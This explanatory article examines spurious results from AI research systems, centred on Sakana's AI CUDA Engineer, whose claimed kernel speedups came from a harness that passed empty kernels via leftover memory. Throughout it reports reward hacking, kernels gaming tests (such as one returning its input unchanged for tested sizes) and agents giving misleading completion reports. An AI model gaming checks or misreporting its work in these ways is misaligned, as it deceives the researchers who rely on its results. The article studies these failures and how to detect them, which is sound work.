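# Spurious breakthroughs announced by AI research systems and the checks that missed them

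## What AI research systems announce and how they check themselves

An AI research system is software that uses a language model to carry out research steps with little human help. It may propose ideas, write code, run experiments and report the results in a paper. Most systems work on machine learning, mathematics or programming, because in those fields a computer can run the whole experiment and score the outcome.

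The people who build AI research systems also automate much of the checking. A built-in check is any test of a result that the system or its builders run before they announce it. A spurious breakthrough is a result that passes the built-in checks but that outsiders then show to be wrong, misdescribed, due to chance or selection, or already known. In one of several cases, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, or GPU) run 150 times faster, but the new kernel was slower than the old one.

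Many results of AI research systems have held up, and the spurious ones show that particular checks failed but don't discredit the rest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a new construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns the smallest sets containing a line in every direction, and a computer has checked the proof step by step. In May 2026, the company announced proofs of nine problems of Paul Erdős, according to the timeline of Lean, a program for checking proofs.

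### From idea to paper

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers, carries out the whole research process. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases. A language model first writes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and discards those too similar to published work. It then writes and runs the experiments, writes the paper, and reviews it.

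Most of the system is devoted to running experiments. In the version that starts without a human-written code template, the experiments form a tree. At each node, a model writes a plan and a program, and the system runs the program. If the program crashes, the system marks the node "buggy" and stores the error message so that it can try to repair the code later. If the program runs, a second model looks at the plots and can still mark the node as buggy, for instance because a legend is missing. The experiments go through four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, in which the system varies or removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the most promising node, and the next stage builds on that node alone.

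A run log is a file that records an experiment's settings and results as it runs. The AI Scientist keeps such a log, but according to the supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the writing stage receives a language model's summary of it. An error in the summary can therefore reach the paper even when the log is correct.

Other systems start from existing work. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave their system a published paper and its code and had it look for an improvement. The published method served as the baseline, which is the existing method or program that an improvement is measured against.

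### Why a search keeps its own errors

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs rather than writing papers. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes its loop as generate, evaluate, select, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the loop in pseudocode. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt. A language model proposes edits to the parent. The system applies the edits, runs and scores the resulting child program, and stores it with its score. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that when the database is full, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some of them.

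AlphaEvolve's candidate solutions are scored by an evaluation harness, a program that runs each candidate and tests whether its output is right. The user normally writes the harness, and AlphaEvolve cannot alter it. If the problem is to find a large graph with a given property, the harness runs the candidate, checks that the graph it produces has the property, and returns the graph's size as the score. Novikov and colleagues write that this mechanism lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model, but this is true only of errors the harness can detect.

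Suppose a search looks for a faster way to sort lists of numbers. The test harness runs each candidate program on ten lists, checks whether the output is in ascending order, and scores the program by its speed relative to the baseline. The model proposes 1,000 candidates. Nearly all of them sort correctly, and the best of these runs 1.3 times as fast as the baseline. One candidate has a bug and returns an empty list. It passes because an empty list has no numbers out of order, and it scores 400 because it does no work. The search keeps it and generates the next round of candidates from it, although the "400-fold speedup" comes entirely from the bug.

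The faulty harness caused trouble because the search tested so many candidates. A programmer who tested a single sorting routine with it would very probably not have hit the flaw. If each candidate independently has probability *p* of hitting a flaw in the harness, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates hits it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one in a thousand, that is 63% after 1,000 candidates and over 99% after 5,000. More generally, a measured score is the true quality plus measurement error, and the search ranks candidates by the sum, so the top candidate is likely to have a large error in its favour, especially where the true differences between candidates are small.

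Reward hacking means raising the measured score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. It can happen without anyone intending it, and users of AlphaEvolve have encountered it repeatedly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work on 67 mathematical problems. One source was a harness that replaced a global condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version. A function can be positive at every point tested and negative in between. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes a cruder case, in which a candidate got a high score from the harness by returning an unexpected type of data. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports apparent perfect scores that came from a weak set of tests or a defect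 in the scoring. These reports come from expert users who were watching for the problem, but they give no rates, so they don't show how common it is. *ThetaEvolve* lists an "unhackable evaluator" among the things the user has to design by hand before the search begins.

### The five built-in checks

The evaluation harness is the first of the usual checks and the only one that tests the result directly. A pass means the candidate's output had the properties someone thought to test, on the selected inputs.

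A completion check is the system's own test of whether it has finished a step. According to the supplement to The AI Scientist, the first stage ends once the code runs without errors. The second ends once the code beats the baseline on metrics that a language model defined just after generating the idea, so a model chooses both the method and the metrics. The article instead ends the second stage once training curves have settled and runs have succeeded on at least two datasets. The third ends when the search has used up its budget. Miyai and colleagues' system marks a program "Non-Buggy" if it produces a result file. None of these rules compares the program with the idea it was supposed to implement. The AI Scientist also has a separate critic that reviews the code and results, but it is prompted never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour, on the grounds that this will come later. The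 system does later repeat experiments with different random seeds.

In looser systems, the only completion check is the agent's report that it is done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested such reports on tasks with files that the agents had to read. In 67.9% of runs, the agents left at least one required file unread, and between 59% and 96% of the incomplete runs, depending on the model, ended in a misleading report. A report can also be wrong when the tests pass. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) includes a database job in which two tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, although its code skipped the required step for tables with a certain kind of key. These are ordinary programming and reviewing tasks, so the rates may not carry over to research, although the reports take the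 same form in both.

An automated reviewer is a language model that reads a paper and scores it as a conference reviewer would. The one in The AI Scientist receives the PDF of the manuscript and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but not the code or the run logs. It produces five independent reviews, with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and a further call to the model merges them into a decision to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues validated it against the decisions of human reviewers at another conference, so it tests whether a text looks like those that reviewers accept.

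AI research systems usually search the literature to check that an idea is new before running any experiment. In the template version of The AI Scientist, the model can send up to ten rounds of queries to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers, and sees the top ten results and their abstracts each time. It is instructed to call the idea novel if sufficient searching finds no paper that overlaps significantly, so a badly worded query can make an existing idea pass as novel. The version without a template has a looser prompt, which asks for at least one search before the model settles on an idea. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 such pipelines in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* and found that their checks vary widely. Some reject ideas based on retrieved papers, one compares wording, and others have a model rate originality, with or without a search. Both versions of The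 AI Scientist check the initial idea, which may differ from the finished result.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formally written proof. It is the strictest of the five checks and the narrowest, since it applies only to theorems stated in a formal language. The Lean reference manual points out that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author intended.

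### Four ways to be spurious

An announced result may rest on a wrong measurement even when every step that uses the measurement is correct. Examples are the empty list in the sorting example and a timer that stops before a kernel has finished. Causes include reward hacking and ordinary bugs in the harness.

A paper may also misdescribe sound experiments. The method in the text may differ from the method in the code, or the numbers may be wrong. A number is unsupported if the system's files do not back it up as the result the paper presents. Some unsupported numbers appear nowhere in the files. Others, called misattributed numbers, are in the files but belong to another experiment, metric or run, so a reader who only searches the logs for the figure will find it and be wrongly reassured. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, had nine agents each write follow-up papers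 to fifteen recent scientific papers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity part of the grading, which covers, among other things, whether values trace back to recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. The standard was strict, because a submission failed if it missed a single criterion, and the grader was itself a language model. Even so, 114 failures is a large number given that the agents had all the files at hand.

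A gain can be measured and described correctly and still come from selection or chance. Selective reporting means running many trials and presenting the best one without saying how many there were. A search loop can do this by design. Miyai and colleagues' system tries modifications for up to 50 rounds and stops once one beats the baseline. If 50 modifications had no real effect and only random variation separated their scores from the baseline's, each of the 51 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, and the chance that at least one modification beat the baseline would be 50 in 51, or 98%. This figure is only an illustration, because real rounds build on each other. But Miyai and colleagues concede that some of their system's successes may be due to chance and would not carry over to other datasets. None of the five built-in checks counts the trials behind the best one.

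Data leakage, in which test data or information about it reaches the method during development, produces a similarly illusory result. The remedy for both problems is a held-out test on data or settings that the system could not see or tune against. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) cites an evaluation of two open-source systems by Luo and colleagues, which found faults including leakage and after-the-fact selection. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them.

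The last possibility is that the result is correct and honestly reported but already known. *RIDAR* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing research agents, includes two separate questions about this in its checklist. One is whether a search actually targeted the claim of novelty. The other is whether the agent presents as its own contribution something contained in prior work that it had found or cited. In the second case, the announcement is spurious even though the literature search worked.

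### An order for checking

These faults can occur together, and an outsider with limited time does best to start with the measurement. The paper, the automated review and the claim of novelty all use the number from the harness, so if the harness is wrong, there is little point in examining the rest. The next step is to compare the paper with the code and run logs to establish what the number refers to. Repeated runs and held-out tests, which check whether the gain is real, are worth doing only after that, because they use computing time and have to test the method that was actually run. The automated reviewer's score can wait until after these steps, because it is based on the text alone and they show how far the text can be trusted. For a theorem, checking the proof and the exact statement replaces checking the measurement. The search for earlier work comes last because it takes the most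 specialist knowledge and requires a precise description of the result, which often differs from the announcement once the other checks are done.

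## The AI CUDA Engineer, whose 150-fold speedup was a slowdown

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. Few people can write fast CUDA code, and most machine learning researchers never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a software library whose built-in operations, such as matrix multiplication, call kernels that specialists have already tuned. Sakana's system tried to write faster kernels for these operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the announcement's claim of "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. Two days after the announcement, Sakana apologised because its evaluation harness had passed kernels that did not do the required computation.

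### How the system wrote kernels

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. In the first, a language model rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs, and the system checks on random inputs that its output matches the original's. In the second, a model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. If the kernel does not compile or gives a wrong output, another call to a model summarizes the error and the translator tries again.

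The third stage searches for faster kernels with a method like AlphaEvolve's. In each of ten rounds, a mixture of language models proposes four kernels, for a total of 40 per operation. The prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest so that the model can infer what made the later ones faster. In the fourth stage, when the system starts on a new operation, it searches an archive of finished kernels for similar operations and adds those kernels to the prompt as examples. The whole process cost about $15 in model fees per kernel and took less than two hours.

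A kernel that passes the correctness test without doing its work becomes a pattern for later candidates, as the empty-list program did in the sorting example. It appears last in the ordered list of examples, where the best kernel goes. Once it is in the archive, the fourth stage can also supply it as an example for a different operation. Lange and colleagues do not report whether bad kernels spread this way, but none of the four stages includes a safeguard against it.

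The operations came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. Its first level has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. The second has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can merge into one, and the third has 50 complete neural network architectures.

### What the paper reported

The speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the new kernel's, both on an Nvidia H100 processor. Lange and colleagues count a kernel as a success if it is at least as fast as PyTorch, and they report success on 186 of the 250 tasks. They give a median speedup of 1.52 for those 186 tasks, but over all 250 it was 1.34. Against torch.compile, a PyTorch tool that optimises code automatically, the system succeeded on 149 tasks.

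A few absurd results hardly move a median, so these figures could be roughly right even with a faulty harness. The headline speedup of 10 to 100 times is much more sensitive to such faults because it comes from the extreme results. Only four of the kernels highlighted in the paper run more than ten times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. They include a diagonal matrix multiplication at 57 times and two sequences with 3D convolutions at about 84 times. Sakana later added a passage about cheating to the paper, but the abstract of the amended version still reports speedups of at least 50 times for these operations.

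### How the harness judged a kernel

The harness ran PyTorch's own version of the operation, called the reference, and compared its output with the candidate kernel's, number by number. Rounding normally causes small differences, so the candidate's output only had to be close. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that the KernelBench benchmark accepted any difference up to 0.01. KernelBench also used inputs of one fixed size for each task, with random values always drawn from the same distribution.

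*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) notes that Sakana timed kernels with CUDA events, which are time stamps that the GPU records as it works, and averaged over 2,000 runs. Averaging removes most of the random variation, but it does not help when a kernel is fast because it skips the work, since all 2,000 runs are then equally misleading.

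### How an empty kernel passed

A kernel needs memory for its output before it runs. The PyTorch function torch.empty reserves a block of memory without clearing it, since a correct kernel will overwrite every number in it. PyTorch also reuses blocks that a program has finished with, because this is faster than requesting new memory from the GPU. A newly reserved block can therefore contain the results of an earlier calculation.

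Suppose the task is to double three numbers and then replace any negative results with zero, and the input is 1, 2, 3. The test then goes as follows.

1. The harness runs the reference. The doubling step writes 2, 4, 6 into memory block A.
2. The second step reads block A, finds nothing negative, and writes 2, 4, 6 into block B as the final answer. PyTorch frees block A but does not erase it.
3. The harness runs the candidate, which reserves space for three numbers. PyTorch assigns it block A, which is the right size and still contains 2, 4, 6.
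4. The candidate has a bug and writes nothing.
5. The harness compares block A with block B. All three differences are zero, so the candidate passes.
6. The harness times the candidate, which finishes almost at once because it does no work.

Running the candidate first, or overwriting the free memory with junk, would have exposed this. A stricter tolerance would not have, because the leftover answer is exactly right. New random inputs would not have helped either, because the harness runs the reference on each one first, which leaves the correct answer in memory when the candidate starts. Lange and colleagues write that they "sanity-check" their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs. If they ran the reference first each time, an empty kernel would have passed on every input.

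### Constant answers and wasteful baselines

Other kernels got their speed from weaknesses in the tasks. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. If the list has 10,000 entries, the average fraction is 0.0001. A kernel that writes 10,000 zeros is usually off by much less than 0.01 at every position, so it passes without computing a softmax.

In some tasks the right answer is the same for every input. One KernelBench task performs a 3D convolution, averages the result over its channels, and then applies softmax, tanh, and a fixed scaling factor. After the averaging, each softmax has only one number *x* as input, and the softmax of a single number is *e*^*x* / *e*^*x* = 1. The output is therefore always tanh(1), about 0.76, times the scaling factor. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and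 colleagues, 2025), the revised study that Sakana published in September, includes a kernel that simply writes this constant and scores a speedup of 124. The kernel's code still has loops for the convolution, but nothing uses their result, so the compiler can delete them.

That kernel gives the right output for the task as KernelBench set it, so testing it on new random inputs would not expose the problem. The mistake is in the description, because people who read that a 3D convolution runs 50 or more times faster will assume that the kernel performs a convolution. The other highlighted 3D convolution has a similar weakness. It ends with a normalisation step that shifts each group of values to average zero, and then averages over all groups. With the normalisation's usual starting settings, the result is close to zero whatever the input.

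The diagonal matrix kernel did do useful work, but it was compared with a wasteful baseline. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, so multiplying by it only rescales each row of the other matrix. KernelBench's reference instead built the full matrix, zeros included, and ran an ordinary matrix multiplication. If the diagonal has *N* entries and the other matrix has *M* columns, that takes *N*²*M* multiplications where *NM* would do, which is a thousand times as many when *N* = 1,000. A PyTorch user could get much of the speedup by rewriting one line, without a new kernel.

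### From the announcement to the apology

The first warning came on 14 February, six days before Sakana's announcement, when METR published its own experiments with language models on KernelBench. Its researchers had inspected the solutions by hand and removed one that was "way too fast". They believed that torch.empty had reused the memory of the correct reference solution, giving the kernel the answer "for free". Sakana's harness had the same fault, and the AI CUDA Engineer paper cites METR's study.

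Sakana announced its system on 20 February and released about 30,000 kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could test them. Users on X soon reported that they could not reproduce the speedups. One of them timed an example that the paper claimed was 150 times faster than PyTorch and found that it was three times slower. A different GPU or software version could not plausibly explain this 450-fold discrepancy. A user called main_horse traced the problem to the way the harness checked correctness.

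By 21 February, the criticism had become harsh. In a post collected on the Japanese wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, the AI researcher Shane Gu complained that Sakana had made a grand announcement without running even intuitive tests. He doubted that a company unable to do basic evaluation could develop products.

In a statement that the same page dates to 22 February, Sakana thanked main_horse and wrote that the system had found a way to "cheat". A "memory exploit in the evaluation code" had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases", and it could also find exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana said it had since made the harness robust against "many" such loopholes and was revising its paper and results. It ended by apologizing to readers for the oversight. The technology site Hackster placed the statement at the top of its earlier article, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI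 CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

According to the amended paper, the memory fault affected "a small percentage of cases". That may well be true, but because the kernels were selected so heavily for speed, even a rare fault can account for most of the headline results.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later gave Nikkei Asia a much lower estimate. Preliminary results pointed to gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or speedups of 1.1 to 2 times, according to Techmeme's summary, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

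### What remained after the revision

The web address of the original announcement now shows the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which contains no headline speedup. For this study, Lange and colleagues ran an updated system, with newer language models, on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels. The average speedup was 3.13-fold, but it fell to 1.49-fold when they left out the tasks they considered compromised. These are new kernels, so the result does not show how many of the February kernels were faulty.

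They excluded 88 of the 200 tasks, using five criteria. Four follow METR's and exclude a task if its outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, vary too little between random seeds, or are too uniform, or if the input barely affects them. For the fifth, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, look for references that were inefficient or included redundant steps. This criterion alone accounts for about 60 of the exclusions, so the figure of 1.49 depends heavily on one model's judgement of inefficiency. It also removes tasks like the diagonal matrix, on which a kernel can be both correct and faster. If both figures are simple means over the tasks they cover, the excluded tasks averaged a speedup of about 5.2.

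The exclusions removed many of the February highlights. The table lists the eight kernels that the original paper singled out in the first two levels, with their speedups over ordinary PyTorch.

| Operation | After translation | After the search | In the September study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a diagonal matrix | 39.63 | 56.76 | Excluded: inefficient reference |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.97 | 5.16 | Kept |
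| Layer normalisation | 2.46 | 7.84 | Kept |
| Cosine similarity loss | 5.46 | 7.0 | Excluded: output barely varies |
| 3D convolution, group normalisation, mean | 112.45 | 84.67 | Excluded: output barely varies |
| 3D transposed convolution, mean, softmax, tanh | 59.19 | 84.01 | Excluded: output barely varies, inefficient reference |
| Matrix multiplication, sum, maximum, average, log-sum-exp | 10.81 | 21.08 | Excluded: inefficient reference |
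| Matrix multiplication, dropout, mean, softmax | 6.47 | 7.21 | Excluded: output barely varies, inefficient reference |

Six of the eight are gone, including all four with speedups above 10. The other two have speedups of 5 and 8. The layer normalisation kernel was slower than torch.compile, running at 0.69 times its speed.

Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several sets of starting weights and several input configurations, and it measures running time in more than one way. The tasks come from practical models, including an image classifier and a Llama language model. Some tasks cover the backward pass, which the February system did not attempt. This is the part of training that computes how to adjust a model's weights. During translation, the output must now match the reference to within 0.00001, a tolerance a thousand times stricter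 than KernelBench's.

On twelve of these tasks, the best speedup in the forward pass was 2.5, and gains in the backward pass were smaller. The kernels for layer normalisation and for a small linear layer lost performance on input sizes that the search had not used, while those for a block of the ResNet image model kept their advantage. METR got a similar average speedup of 2.01 after filtering the tasks and adding harder ones, though it took the best kernel from several models and counted every failure as a speedup of 1. Gains of this size are credible and useful, and they agree with Ha's lower estimate. But the comparisons were with fairly plain PyTorch code, so they do not show that the system can beat expert kernels.

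#### The language-model verifier

In the September system, language models also check each proposed kernel before it runs on a GPU. One verifier looks for compilation errors, one for memory access errors and one for numerical errors. The system generates eight kernels per round and sends the four with the most approvals to the hardware test. Lange and colleagues tuned each verifier on 30 kernels, half of them faulty. Accuracy was 82% for compilation, 80% for memory access and 73% for numerical errors, where guessing would give 50%. With only 30 kernels, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

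The verifiers worked well as a filter. In the forward pass, they raised the share of valid kernels among those reaching the GPU from 55–70% to 80–85%, which saves hardware time. But the reported accuracies are for ordinary programming errors, so they do not measure how often a verifier would notice a kernel that writes a constant or gets its answer from leftover memory. The verifiers also miss about a quarter of numerical cases, so they could not replace a sound harness.

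The February kernels remained public, and later research used them in a comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* took the fastest kernel marked correct, reviewed it for gaming, and replaced it with the next fastest if it failed. The benchmark's developers have also made changes, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* includes a guideline for ruling out physically impossible speedups.

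### A cheating system or a careless test

Sakana said its system had found exploits. This fits how such a search behaves, and some of the weaknesses came with the benchmark. KernelBench was the standard test for this kind of work, and METR had dropped 45 of its 250 tasks. Kyo Takano, a Japanese commentator, defended Sakana similarly on the wiki page. Takano argued that the harness had used matching outputs as a proxy for matching computations, and that the result of the preceding calculation had passed the check in a way people could detect only afterwards.

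METR's study is strong evidence against that defence. Its researchers had found the same fault before Sakana's announcement by examining a result that seemed too fast. Lange and colleagues knew of the study and knew that METR had filtered the tasks. They chose to use the unfiltered tasks to keep the comparison with earlier results simple, and relied on their own inspection of the top kernels.

The published evidence does not establish that a model set out to fool the harness, as the word "cheat" also suggests. A kernel that fails to write its output because of a bug can pass the memory test by accident, and the search then selects it for its speed. The 112-fold and 59-fold speedups on the two 3D convolutions appeared before the search, in the translation stage, where the prompts did not ask for speed.

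Critics also complained that such numbers should have prompted a second look. Tri Dao, who created the widely used FlashAttention kernels, reportedly put Sakana's results at about 30 times the theoretical maximum of the hardware. The amended paper also has warning signs that a reader could spot without knowing anything about hardware. The search starts from the translated kernel and looks for faster ones, yet for cross-entropy loss the table of highlights gives a speedup of 8.97 before the search and 5.16 after it. For the 3D convolution with group normalisation, the final speedup is 84.67 in that table and as high as 128.51 in a chart. Different runs may explain the gaps, but then the timings were too unstable to justify reporting speedups to two decimal places.

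The paper's count of "verified" kernels also looks wrong. For the third level of KernelBench, the paper lists 3,271 correct and 2,249 incorrect kernels, but its breakdown of errors by type adds up to 3,271. The two columns were probably swapped, in which case 16,459 kernels in the archive passed the harness, not the 17,481 given in the paper.

The critics have the stronger argument on the main point, because Sakana built the harness, chose which results to announce, and could have caught the error by checking the few headline kernels by hand. One failure is not enough to support Gu's conclusion about the company's ability to make products. Sakana released the kernels that allowed others to find the fault, acknowledged it within two days, and later excluded its own best results. But the amended paper describes the harness as fixed while advertising speedups of 50 times and more, which came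 from weak tasks that the repair left in place.

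## How to test a claimed speedup

Some claimed speedups are impossible on the hardware, and a reader can rule them out with a calculator. The other tests require the kernel's source code, then a GPU, and finally a complete application to run the kernel in. It makes sense to run the tests in this order, from least work to most, because a kernel that fails one doesn't need the rest.

### Comparing the claim with the hardware limit

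A GPU can do only so much arithmetic per second, and it can move only so many bytes per second between its memory and its processing units. The shortest possible running time is therefore

*T* = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes ÷ peak bytes per second).

The formula takes the larger of the two times rather than their sum, because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published a worked example with KernelBench v0.1, its revision of the benchmark. The example multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number.

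1. Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions. The total is 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations.
2. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
3. The kernel has to read two matrices and write one. That is 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 megabytes.
4. The H100's memory can move at most 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.
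5. The larger figure is the limit. If a kernel's reported time is below 0.138 milliseconds, either it did not do the multiplication or the timing is wrong.

The minimum time also limits the speedup. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds for this multiplication, no kernel could be more than 0.2 ÷ 0.138 = 1.45 times as fast. The real limit is lower, because the calculation assumes that every processing unit is always busy and that launching the kernel takes no time. The lab recommends looking more closely even at kernels that only just reach the calculated limit.

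The test can also raise false alarms, because it assumes that the task needs all the operations in the reference program. The diagonal matrix task in KernelBench needs only a small fraction of them, so a correct kernel could beat a limit based on the reference program. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) calculated limits automatically for 235 tasks from 124 AI models. Their tool has the same weakness, because it considers input sizes but not input values. When a kernel beats the limit, they check both.

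Many false speedups stay well within the limit, especially if the baseline is slow. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the hardware required. Their benchmark, which Nvidia runs, therefore scores a kernel by

*S* = (*T*_b − *T*) ÷ [(*T*_k − *T*) + (*T*_b − *T*)],

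where *T*_k is the kernel's time and *T*_b is the time of an already optimised baseline. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

### Making sure the kernel does the work

The next step is to read the code and run it once under a profiler, a tool that lists the kernels a GPU executes and how long each takes. The Stanford lab has seen programs that contain a new kernel but never call it, and others that call one of Nvidia's own library functions instead. *Kevin* (2025) reports that a model trained to write CUDA kernels sometimes copied the reference program. In all these cases the output is correct and the measured time may be too, but the claim that the system wrote a faster kernel is false.

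Wrong output is harder to spot. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) classified 683 failures and found that in 257 of them the kernel ran and returned an array of the right shape but with the wrong numbers. A correctness test should catch these, but KernelBench's test is loose. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) showed in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* that an all-zero output passes on 4 of 60 single-operation tasks. Lin and colleagues' harness rejects such an output unless the right answer is zero.

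A kernel that reads uninitialized memory may pass a correctness check by luck. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that combined a linear layer, dropout and softmax and appeared to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch. It was reading such memory, yet it passed all the company's checks until the team added one for determinism. A determinism check runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input and rejects it if the outputs differ. A kernel that always writes the same wrong constant would still pass, so it helps to change the inputs as well.

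### Changing the inputs

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard KernelBench test used only inputs between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exploited this with a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever the array had the size used in the test, for a reported speedup of 374 times. The kernel ran a proper ReLU on arrays of any other size, so testing it on different sizes would not have exposed the error.

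Zhang and colleagues kept the input sizes fixed and ran each kernel on the original values, on those values multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on those values with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposed most of the failures. KernelBench v0.1 also lets users choose the random distribution of the inputs.

These tests show whether the output is right, but not whether the kernel stays fast under other conditions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested this on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography, using an Apple processor. In each search, one of three language models revised a kernel for 10 to 15 rounds, and the program kept a revision only if it scored higher on a few measured settings. Gallego then ran the final kernel on a held-out setting, such as a new problem size or a different distribution of data.

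Of the 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the measured settings, 16 (30%) failed on the held-out setting. The table lists six of them, with their speedups over the starting kernel.

| Task | Model | Measured settings | Held-out setting | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, a step in cryptographic proofs | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the measured polynomial degree |
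| 3D Fourier transform | GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for the measured sizes |
| Carry-less multiplication | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | Shared routine tuned for the measured mode |
| Cryptographic table lookup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output | Wrong constant in code that the search never ran |
| Sorting numbers into buckets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Method suited only to evenly spread data |
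| 3D wave simulation | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | Starting kernel already near the hardware limit |

Nine of the 16 were tuned to the measured settings, three used a strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes, and two gave wrong results. The other two were harmless because the held-out setting left no room for improvement. That leaves 14 real faults, or 26% of the wins. This count may be too low because three task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake. Models wrote special code for it, and four kernels with such code counted as successes. When Gallego removed the information and repeated those searches, the special code disappeared, and one kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

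Gallego ran only one search for each combination of task and model, on one chip, so the 30% is a rough figure. With 53 wins, the true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 44%. The study is more useful for showing how the failures happen. Eight of the nine tuned kernels gave correct output on the held-out setting but ran slower than the kernel they started from, so a held-out test has to measure speed as well as correctness.

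Zhang and colleagues regard writing a kernel for one array size as ordinary good practice in CUDA. In Gallego's tasks it was a fault because the kernels were supposed to work in general. A company that announces a faster Fourier transform without naming the array sizes is also promising code that works in general.

#### Why a few more test settings do not help much

Gallego also worked out how far a search can inflate its own score. Suppose a harness tests every candidate on the same *N* settings, drawn at random, and sends a total of *k* bits of feedback to the search. If *B* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible score, then with probability 1 − β the true average score is no more than *r* below the measured one, where

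*r* = *B* √{[(*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)] ÷ 2*N*}.

If a search runs for ten rounds and the harness reports only whether each candidate beat the previous best, *k* = 10. With three settings and 95% confidence, *r* is 1.33*B*, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the measured score provides no guarantee. Reducing *r* to a tenth of the range would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 with the detailed timings that Gallego's harness returned.

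These numbers are only illustrative, because real test settings are usually chosen by hand. But they show why one setting the search has never used can be more informative than several extra settings it has used. The setting must also be hard to guess. Models wrote special code for standard cryptographic sizes even though nobody had told them those sizes. Tests with array sizes of 192 and 1536 exposed kernels tuned for powers of two.

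### Timing all the work

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. A timer on one stream does not count work on another, so a program that moves its computation to a second stream can appear to finish almost at once. Waiting for every stream to finish before stopping the timer prevents this error.

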